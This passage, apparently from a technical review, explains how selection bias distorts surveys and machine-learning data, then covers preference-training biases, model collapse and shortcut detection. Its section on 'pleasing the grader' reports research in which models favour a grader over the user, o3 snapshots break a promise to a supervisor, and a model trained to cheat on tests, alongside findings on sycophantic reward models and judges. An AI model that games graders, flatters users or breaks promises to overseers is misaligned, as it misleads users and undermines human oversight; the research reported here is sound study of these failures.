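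Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for errors like this. Let R be 1 for each person whose answer is in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and let G be the quantity of interest. The sample average is the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R, which is f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. This covariance is the correlation ρ between R and G times their two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Therefore

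error of the sample average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of G. The identity needs no assumption about how people entered the sample, only that the recorded values are true.

Suppose half of a population is vaccinated, and 2% of vaccinated people answer a survey but only 1% of the others do. Two thirds of the answers then come from vaccinated people, so the survey overestimates the vaccination rate by 16.7 percentage points, although ρ, the correlation between being vaccinated and answering, is only 0.04. A random sample of nine people would typically be about as far off. If the organisers double both response rates, they get twice as many answers and the same error. Increasing f, the fraction of the population that answers, would reduce the error if ρ stayed the same, but ρ rises to 0.06 and cancels the gain.

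Something similar happened in the United States in 2021. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki et al., 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 |
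| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 |

In April, the Delphi-Facebook survey's weekly estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. But the usual formula gives a margin of error of only about 0.2 points for 250,000 random responses. Collecting more responses therefore reduced the survey's calculated margin of error without making its estimate more accurate.

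Part of the error came from who responded. Adults with no education beyond high school made up 21% of the Delphi-Facebook sample, even after weighting by age and gender, compared with 39% of the population. The Household Pulse survey did adjust for education and race, but it still overestimated vaccine uptake by more than ten points in late May. Vaccinated people were probably more likely to respond than unvaccinated people of the same race and education, so the chance of responding depended on vaccination status, which the survey was trying to measure.

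The correlation ρ cannot be estimated from the sample alone, according to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023), because the sample has no data on the people it missed. Researchers could calculate it here only because official vaccination counts existed. The same study found that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was off by 37 points on average, while one with 2,700 was off by 14. But small surveys are not reliably better. Bradley and colleagues found that two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the official figure.

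The designers of the Delphi-Facebook survey replied that they had built it to track changes and compare places. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, accept that it overestimated vaccination but point out that Meng's identity concerns only averages. By early May, the survey's ranking of the states had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the official ranking. By summer, ranking the states equally well would have required a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000 people. Their reply is convincing about rankings, which stay accurate if selection distorts every state's figure by a similar amount, but less convincing about change over time. The survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

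### Test sets with the same fault

Developers usually set aside a random part of their data as a test set, so the same selection probabilities shape both the training set and the test set. The measured error rate is also a sample average, so Meng's identity applies to it, with G equal to 1 when the model is wrong about a case and 0 when it is right. If people rarely record the cases that the model gets wrong, the measured error rate is too low, and a larger test set does not correct it.

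Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of common cases and 40% of unusual ones. If unusual cases make up 2% of the data but 20% of the cases the model is used on, its error rate will be 5.7% on a test drawn from that data and 12% in use.

When selection depends on the label, a developer who picks the model with the higher test score can end up with the worse model. Suppose 40% of the patients with a certain kind of X-ray have pneumonia, and the archive keeps positive cases four times as often as negative ones. In the archive, 73% of these patients have pneumonia. A model that answers "pneumonia" for all of them is right 73% of the time on a test set drawn from the archive, but only 40% in the hospital. A model that answers "no pneumonia" for all of them is right 27% of the time on the test set and 60% in the hospital.

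### Equal scores, different behaviour

A same-source test also cannot distinguish models that differ only on unrecorded cases. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training domain. D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe the main experiments in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*. The researchers used the same procedure to train 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples.

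All 50 models scored nearly the same on ordinary ImageNet test images. When the images were altered, for instance by blurring them or changing the contrast, scores on some tests varied by orders of magnitude more. A model that did well with one alteration did not necessarily do well with another. The pattern was similar for a larger model that was first trained on 300 million images and then fine-tuned repeatedly with only the seed changed, so a very large dataset had not removed the problem.

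Medical models behaved the same way. Networks that detect eye disease varied more in performance on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test. Networks that classify skin conditions had stable overall accuracy, but their accuracy for particular skin types depended on the seed. In language tasks, the seed affected how much a model relied on links between gender and occupation. Some of the 50 copies handled a given alteration well, so these experiments do not show that every network fails under a distribution shift. But it was not possible to pick out those copies from their ordinary test scores.

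### Why reweighting can wear off

If designers know the selection probabilities, they can try to correct for them with *importance weighting*, which multiplies each example's loss by P(x, y) ÷ P_train(x, y), a ratio proportional to 1/s(x, y). In the X-ray archive, each younger patient would count ten times as much as an older one. The method cannot help where s is zero, because there are no examples to weight. It works well for a model too simple to fit all the data, since the weights determine which errors matter most. A large network may fit every example, in which case there are no errors left to weight.

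In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 pictures of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many new pictures the networks called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had practically disappeared for most weights. It also disappeared when they mislabeled 5% of the training pictures, because the networks could fit those too. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated experiments of this kind and again found that the effect faded.

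The preference for wide margins explains why weighting examples matters less and less as training continues. An example with score m contributes a gradient of about e⁻ᵐ, so multiplying its loss by w has the same effect as lowering its score by ln w. For a weight of 256, that reduction is about 5.5, which is large when scores are around 5 but only about 1% of the score when scores reach 500.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that, for linear models, if a straight boundary can separate the classes, importance weights change how quickly training approaches the maximum-margin boundary but not the boundary itself. If no straight boundary can separate them, the weights do affect the final solution.

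Removing examples has a more lasting effect than weighting them, because it changes which points constrain the decision boundary. When Byrd and Lipton discarded many pictures of one class, the networks assigned more new pictures to the other class, and weighting the remaining pictures more heavily did not correct the imbalance. Discarding some examples from the larger class can therefore be an alternative to weighting if the dataset is big enough.

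Weights still matter if training stops before the scores grow very large. The language model BERT usually gets three or four passes through the data during fine-tuning, but its predictions took over 100 passes to settle when the weights were extreme. A penalty on large network parameters also preserves some of the effect, because it limits the scores. *Dropout*, which switches off random units during training, does not limit the scores and did not help. But with early stopping or a penalty, the strength of the correction no longer depends only on the weights the designers calculated. It also depends on the stopping time or the penalty.

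In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found a similar dependence in a related method. The method minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, rather than using fixed weights. In Waterbirds, the smallest group was waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 training images. The table gives each network's accuracy on its worst group.

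| Training | Waterbirds, average loss | Waterbirds, worst-group loss | CelebA, average loss | CelebA, worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, the networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, so even the worst group had hardly any loss left to reduce. Training to minimize the worst group's loss made no difference on CelebA, although it helped on Waterbirds. Adding a strong penalty or stopping early prevented a perfect fit, and the choice of loss then mattered a great deal. Networks trained on the average loss became worse for the smallest groups, because fitting those groups badly barely raises the average. A stronger penalty did not help a language model on natural language inference,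 though early stopping did. The method also requires someone to know the relevant groups and label them in the training data.

### Quantity and variety at scale

Training on broader data has made image models more robust. The best-known case is OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on captioned images from the web and handled distribution shifts much better than earlier classifiers. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested several explanations. The number of training images, the use of language and the loss function accounted for little or none of the improvement, while changing the source of the images had a substantial effect. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) treats the question as still open and cites work arguing that descriptive captions also help when the dataset is large enough.

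A much larger experiment varied the number of different examples while keeping the amount of training fixed. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion image–text pairs from the web and drew random subsets of one billion and ten billion. Every model in the comparison processed 100 billion examples, so training on the smaller subsets repeated each pair many times. The table gives error rates for the largest model.

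| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Naming household objects in Dollar Street | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Identifying where Dollar Street photographs come from | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion image-text pairs made no significant difference across the standard Western-oriented tests. It helped much more with identifying where photographs came from, raising a medium-sized model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. But the models improved only slightly at naming the objects in the photographs, so the result is better evidence that they learned regional differences than that they work equally well everywhere.

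The three datasets came from the same source, so more data from one source can help when selection makes some cases rare but not absent. The Indian language Telugu, for example, makes up less than 0.04% of the web, so a billion pairs include at most 400,000 in Telugu, and 100 billion include up to 40 million. But additional data did not change the models' associations between gender and occupation. If an association is equally strong throughout a source, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of it but does not weaken it.

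Filtering can undo the gain in variety. Wang and colleagues used CLIP, a common quality filter, to select five billion images with closely matching captions. Models trained on the filtered data did worse on cultural diversity, and more data did not remove the problem. The filtered set kept only English captions, which probably explains some of the loss.

Variety can also help without a larger dataset, as it did when Liu and He mixed six image collections. Marty and colleagues predict that more diverse training environments reduce how much data a learner needs before it stops relying on a shortcut. Wang and colleagues raised each of seven rare languages from between 0.001% and 0.267% of the training examples to 1%. This significantly improved results for those languages and on the cultural tests, with little effect on common languages. The extra weight may have kept its effect because a model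 cannot perfectly fit billions of noisy web captions, whereas it can fit the cat and dog pictures that Byrd and Lipton used.

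## What do language models pick up from human raters and from other models?

A language model learns from web text how people write, but not which of two answers they would prefer. Developers therefore train it further on people's judgements of its answers, and increasingly on judgements and text from other models. Each source introduces its own distortions, which the training method can strengthen.

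### How preference training works

Preference training usually follows a round of fine-tuning on good example answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a *reward model*, a network that scores answers. They then adjust the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with.

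The usual reward model assumes that people's choices depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make people's recorded choices most probable.

In the last step, developers look for the answer probabilities π that maximise

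average score − β × KL(π, π_ref).

Here π_ref is the starting model's probabilities, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π ÷ π_ref) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers need the penalty because the reward model makes mistakes, and training on the score alone tends to produce answers that score well because of those mistakes.

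The best π has a simple form. The two terms combine into −β times the average of log[π(y) ÷ (π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β))], where y is an answer. Apart from a constant, this is −β times the divergence between π and a distribution proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β). A divergence can't be less than zero, and it reaches zero when the two distributions are equal, so

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

For any two answers, training therefore multiplies the starting odds by e raised to the difference in their scores divided by β.

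### The starting model's leanings

The starting odds remain in that formula. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the penalty passes on the starting model's leanings even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, so the reward model scores apples 0.85 points higher. The table shows how often the trained model recommends apples.

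| Starting model | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 58% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 90% | 96% |

The result matches people's 70% only when the starting model gives both answers equal probability and β is one. A weaker penalty reduces the influence of the starting model but exaggerates the majority's preference. With no penalty, even a 51% majority is enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time. Xiao and colleagues call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse" and cite earlier work in which language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99%.

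A different extra term rewards varied answers, and a model trained with it scores best when its answers match the proportions of people's preferences. Using this term instead reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% in one language model and 41% in another, so the usual penalty probably contributes to the problem.

Matching the proportion of people who choose each answer is a sensible aim for questions of taste, but not for questions with a correct answer. If 70% of raters pick the correct answer to a sum, a good model should give that answer every time.

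### A liking for familiar text

Raters' choices can also depend on how familiar an answer feels. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, point to research in psychology showing that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. They call the resulting preference for conventional text *typicality bias*. To represent it, they use the starting model's own probabilities as a measure of how typical an answer is, and write the score as

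r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y),

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum turns the extra term into a power of π_ref, because e^((α/β) × log π_ref) equals π_ref^(α/β). The result is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(y)/β).

Suppose a model knows three equally good jokes about coffee and tells them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. This can happen even if raters don't find the first joke funnier, because the optimisation amplifies their slight preference for the familiar. If α were zero, the three jokes would keep their original probabilities.

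To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using one language model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each with a margin of 0.07.

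These estimates are good evidence that the exponent α is positive, but they don't give its size. They use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is 100 times as large for an answer of 100 tokens. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. More typical text may be clearer, so part of α may reflect something that raters are right to value.

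The trained models still seem to retain the less typical answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer at a time, creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. When asked repeatedly to name a US state, a model repeated a few, such as California and Texas. When it was asked for probabilities instead, the probability it gave each state closely matched how often that state's name appears in a large collection of web text.

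*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case. When prompts asked for a choice among options with equal probabilities, more than 94% of calls produced the same option. For some prompts, the odds in favour of that option were more than a million to one. Sampling at a temperature of 2, which makes the probabilities more even, would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. The paper traces the problem to the training that teaches models to follow instructions, which includes more than preference training.

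### Other causes of repetitive answers

Researchers call this loss of variety *mode collapse*. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested whether it is unavoidable. They measured the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. For the three jokes, that chance is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 before preference training and 0.64 after it. The ratio of the model's chance to the chance for people is above one when the model is too repetitive and below one when it is too varied. If people told the jokes with the original probabilities, the trained model's ratio would be 1.69.

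Researchers gave survey questions from three large opinion studies to four small language models already trained to follow instructions. Three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where one is the human level. The researchers then fine-tuned all four on real people's answers. Beyond about 3,000 examples, every model's typical ratio was within 10% of one on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer examples sometimes moved the ratio further from one. For the model that started closest to the human level, it rose to 2.2 on one survey before recovering.

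Before fine-tuning on human solutions, two of the four models gave more varied answers to programming problems than human programmers did, and two gave less varied ones. The fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level. Instruction training therefore doesn't always leave a model with too little variety, and a shortage of data from the group it should imitate can make its answers either too varied or not varied enough.

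Chance errors in a learner's estimates are enough to push it towards repetition. Suppose a learner estimates a fair coin's probability of heads from a few flips and is equally likely to get 0.4 or 0.6. Its average estimate is correct, but under either estimate two flips match with probability 0.52, compared with 0.5 for the real coin. A learner that starts with very even probabilities can instead repeat itself too little until the data have shifted those probabilities far enough.

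The study is good evidence that low variety is not a fixed limit of language models. It doesn't test typicality bias, because the researchers fine-tuned on people's own answers rather than on comparisons. Skobelev and colleagues point out that the effects of preference training do not fade as the number of comparisons grows. These effects are present at the optimum itself, so more comparisons only bring the model closer to that optimum.

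Evidence is mixed on which stage of training reduces the variety of a model's answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning on example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After preference training, for 40% to 79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning. Some of that agreement is desirable, since many such questions have one correct answer. Skobelev and colleagues cite another comparison, in which some families of models lost most of their variety during fine-tuning on examples and others during preference training.

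Some repetition has a much more specific source. Hamilton and Mimno, also cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, traced one open model's repeated stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data for its later training. A general preference for familiar text would not predict the name Elias.

### Lists, jargon and flattery

Reward models can also learn to give answers higher scores for features that people don't value. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and *sycophancy*, which is excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite 100 answers to exaggerate it, then rewrite the results to remove it, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both versions. Three people chose between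 the two versions of each answer, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the version that each of four reward models scored higher.

Averaged over the five features, a feature's strength correlated at +0.36 with reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on well over a third of the pairs. Lists caused the least disagreement, about 15%, because the reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and people usually liked it too. Disagreement exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness.

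Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 of the comparisons that had trained these reward models. When only one of two answers used a list, people had picked that answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. A reward model can apparently turn a slight preference in its data into a strong one. This resembles the shortcuts that image networks learn, because a technical word is easier to detect than a correct explanation.

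However, the gap between +0.36 and −0.12 doesn't measure this enlargement exactly, because part of the gap comes from a distribution shift. The training comparisons used ordinary answers, in which jargon may accompany real expertise, whereas the test pairs exaggerated the jargon and kept the rest of the answer much the same. Different people also judged the two sets.

Optimisation then carries the reward model's preference into the language model. Suppose the reward model gives answers with lists one extra point, β is 0.5 and the starting model uses lists in 20% of its answers. Training multiplies the odds of a list by e², or about 7.4, so lists appear in 65% of answers even if they don't make the answers better.

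People picked the sycophantic version in about half of the pairs. The reward models picked it about as often, but often in different pairs. Three commercial language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. Developers who replace human raters with judges like these could therefore train a model to flatter more than people want.

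### Pleasing the grader

In much recent reinforcement learning, an automatic *grader* scores the model's work, for instance by running tests on its code. Two goals then earn the same reward, as with the coin at the end of the CoinRun level. The model can do what its developers intend or do whatever it expects the grader to approve, and the two differ only when the grader is wrong. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second tendency *reward-seeking*. In one of its examples, a user asked for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

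To measure the tendency, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents describing a grader that rewards one style of code and users or developers who want the opposite style. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but not how any model behaved, so the models had no example to imitate. The parties' preferences had to conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it, and follow it to help them.

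Højmark and colleagues applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Later snapshots sided with the grader more often than earlier ones, while their choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The documents described the grader as preferring honesty and OpenAI's leadership as preferring that the model finish the task, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

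| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot had broken its promise about 87% of the time even before this fine-tuning. Most of the effect therefore came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. Those documents made the model honest even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished no matter what.

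The researchers checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. They trained three copies of an open model, one to flatter users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership, and the method correctly identified the favoured party each time on short programming tasks. For a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The team's shorter account from 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, also reports the honesty pattern in a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports.

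The evidence so far covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the settings they tested, which were mostly coding. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji tried to repeat the result and did not find the effect. That test used Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the failed replication which conditions the effect needs.

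Variety in the training tasks is one proposed condition for reward-seeking to become common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* makes a similar prediction using a toy model, where enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

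Suppose a strategy's weight grows by 1% each time it earns a reward, and a habit that suits one kind of task starts with 1,000 times the weight of reasoning about the grader. If all 1,000 rounds of training use that task and both strategies always succeed, the ratio stays at 1,000 to 1. If the rounds are instead spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each with its own habit, each habit is rewarded in only ten rounds and grows by about 10%. Reasoning about the grader is rewarded in all 1,000 rounds and grows by a factor of about 21,000, so it ends with about 19 times the weight of any single habit.

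This argument explains why a general strategy might beat many narrow ones, but working out what the user wants is also a general strategy. The grader's mistakes, rather than variety alone, favour following the grader over the user, because only a model that follows the grader earns the reward in those cases. More examples also help less here than in CoinRun, where moving the coin separated the two goals. If developers correct a grader's mistake, a model that seeks the grader's approval will follow the corrected grader and still earn full reward.

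### When learners teach learners

Language models now write much of the text that later models learn from, so one model's biases can enter the next one's training data. Griffiths and Kalish analysed such chains of learning in 2007 to study how languages change as each generation learns from the last. They called the process *iterated learning*.

In a simple example, each learner in a chain estimates a coin's rate of heads from ten flips, then produces ten new flips at that estimated rate for the next learner. All of them start with the same prior belief, Beta(5,5), which is equivalent to having already seen five heads and five tails. A learner that sees h heads therefore estimates the rate as (5 + h) ÷ 20. If the original coin has a rate of 0.9, the first learner sees nine heads on average, which gives an estimate of 14 ÷ 20 = 0.7. The second then sees seven heads on average and estimates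 0.6, and the third estimates 0.55. Individual chains vary, but on average each generation halves the distance to 0.5, the mean of the shared prior, so the original coin has less and less influence on the estimates.

More data per generation only slows this down. With 90 flips, each learner keeps nine tenths of the distance, so the expected estimate is still 0.64 after ten generations but about 0.50 after fifty.

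Griffiths and Kalish proved a stronger result for learners that draw their estimate at random from their updated beliefs. After enough generations, the estimates follow the prior distribution, whatever the first data were. If learners instead choose the most probable hypothesis, the outcome also depends on how much data passes between generations. A neural network has no explicit prior, but its inductive bias plays a similar role, so a long chain of networks would probably drift towards the functions that their architecture and training favour.

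### Model collapse and the original data

A chain can lose information even if its learners have no prior. Suppose each learner copies the share of heads it sees in ten flips. If the rate of heads starts at 0.9, its expected value stays there, but there is a 35% chance that the first ten flips include no tails, in which case no later learner will ever see one. The variety in the flips, measured as p × (1 − p), where p is the rate of heads, shrinks on average by a tenth with each generation, so about 65% of it is gone after ten generations.

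This kind of decline in models that train on earlier models' output is called *model collapse*. Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known in 2024, when they found that rare cases tend to disappear first. Their models trained mainly on the previous generation's output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that people don't usually delete the old data. They found that the decline stopped at a limited level when they added each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing that data.

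The coin example is consistent with the reply. If the learners without a prior keep every earlier flip and add ten new ones each time, the average loss of variety never exceeds about 16%, however long the chain. Each new batch is a smaller share of the data, so its random errors matter less.

For the learners with the Beta(5,5) prior, keeping the original flips also stops the drift, but the estimate stays at the first learner's value. The second learner has ten original flips with nine heads and ten new ones with an expected seven, so on average it estimates (5 + 16) ÷ 30 = 0.7. Later learners can also expect to reach 0.7. Keeping the old data stops the error from growing but doesn't correct the first learner's mistake, and it preserves any distortion that people put into the original collection.

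Keeping old data alongside model outputs gives less protection against collapse if someone selects which outputs to keep. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated chains in which a filter favoured outputs close to a limited set of reference examples. In one simulation with many extreme values, adding new data to the old without the filter kept the average size of the deviations near its starting value of 2.0. With the filter, it fell to about 0.24 even though the old data remained. When filtered output replaced the old data, a small cluster of cases disappeared completely at two of three sample sizes and almost disappeared at the third. A rater who prefers typical text filters outputs in a similar way, so preference training could gradually remove rare styles even if the old data is kept.

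### Traits in unrelated data

Filtering by content may also miss some of what one model passes to another. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues made a language model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on them. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards. They called the effect *subliminal learning*. Harmful tendencies also passed through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

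The model with two weights shows how this is possible. Suppose a teacher and a student both start with weights (1, 1), and further training moves the teacher to (1, 2), so it relies more on the second input. The student then learns to match the teacher on a single case with inputs (1, 1). The teacher's answer is 3 and the student's is 2, so gradient descent moves the student to (1.5, 1.5). For inputs (0, 1), which were not in its training data, the student's answer has risen from 1 to 1.5, halfway to the teacher's answer of 2.

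Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for networks in general. If the teacher and student share their starting weights and the teacher has changed only slightly, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs will not move the student further from the teacher. In the experiments, the preference for owls generally did not pass between models built on different starting networks. The numbers therefore seem to carry the trait through details that affect only networks much like the one that generated them, and a person reading the numbers would find nothing about owls.

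## How can a distortion be found and corrected?

Nobody could have found the preference for owls by reading the number sequences. Researchers therefore look for distortions mainly by testing how trained models behave. Each test relies on some knowledge of what might be wrong, and so do most methods of correction.

### Inputs on which the features disagree

The most direct test uses cases in which the intended feature and a suspected shortcut point to different answers, such as a waterbird on land. The Waterbirds dataset has two kinds of bird and two kinds of background, which make four groups. A model's *worst-group accuracy* is its accuracy on the group it handles worst. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that a network with standard training scored 98.1% on average but 74.9% on its worst group.

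A test set can also reverse the link between label and shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares such test sets with ones that keep or remove the link. In an experiment with handwritten digits, where writing style was the shortcut, the reversed set was the most informative. Correction methods improved on standard training by 3% to about 10% on that set.

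Such tests cover only shortcuts that someone already suspects. A model that fails them may still have learned the intended feature. The tests also need enough conflicting cases. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) imitated a small medical dataset with 1,000 images, using 200 of them for validation, or choosing between models and settings. In one version the shortcut matched the label in 98% of images, which left two validation images in each conflicting group. A model that gets 70% of such images right would score 100% on two of them about half the time. Delzer and Bender found that having so few conflicting images made choosing models and settings unreliable.

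### Baselines and splits by source

A source-only baseline predicts using only the hospital, author or laboratory that a case came from, like the ranking by hospital alone in the pneumonia study. If it scores nearly as well as the full model, the full model's score is weak evidence that the model has learned anything beyond the source.

Blevins and Quigley recommend that benchmark designers keep a record of sources and report such baselines. The choice of measure affects the comparison. In their own experiment, the model based on authors and the model based on molecular structure almost tied on AUROC. Among the molecules each model ranked highest, 64% were active for the author model and 70% for the structure model, but both figures varied widely between test splits. A baseline can test only the sources that someone recorded, and a high baseline score doesn't prove that the full model uses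 the source.

Blevins and Quigley also recommend putting all the cases from one author, laboratory or hospital in either the training set or the test set. A model that relies on recognising its sources then loses that advantage on the test set. This test misses any distortion that the sources share. Suppose every hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients who are too ill to stand. Signs of the portable machine will then predict pneumonia in both sets. Splitting by author has the same weakness if all chemists leave out their failures.

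### What a model of planets learned about gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) introduced a test called an *inductive bias probe*. They fine-tune a trained model on many small invented datasets and examine how it extends each one to new inputs. The test requires a theory of what the model should have learned, but researchers don't need to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand.

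In the board game Othello, for example, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The researchers gave each position a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned models on a small set of labelled games. A model that has learned to track positions should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position and be able to tell different positions apart.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions of the planets' next positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. In Newton's theory, those positions depend on the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of these quantities. The model's answers were often similar for orbits in very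 different states and different for orbits in similar states.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. After seeing 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to match the model's predictions. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out the distance. For a comparison model that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly, the program found the correct law every time.

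The transformer had learned to continue orbits very accurately, but it had not learned a law of gravity that it could apply to a new task. Similarly, predicting the next move had only required the Othello models to identify legal moves, and they nearly always chose one. But when the researchers fine-tuned one of these models to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

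In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with gravity to choices in the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so at the start of training the model had no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates for a single planet and added noise to the inputs during training, which made the model more robust to its own errors. They also varied how many past positions the model could use.

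Two positions are enough for Newton's method. Over a short time step h,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + h² × acceleration,

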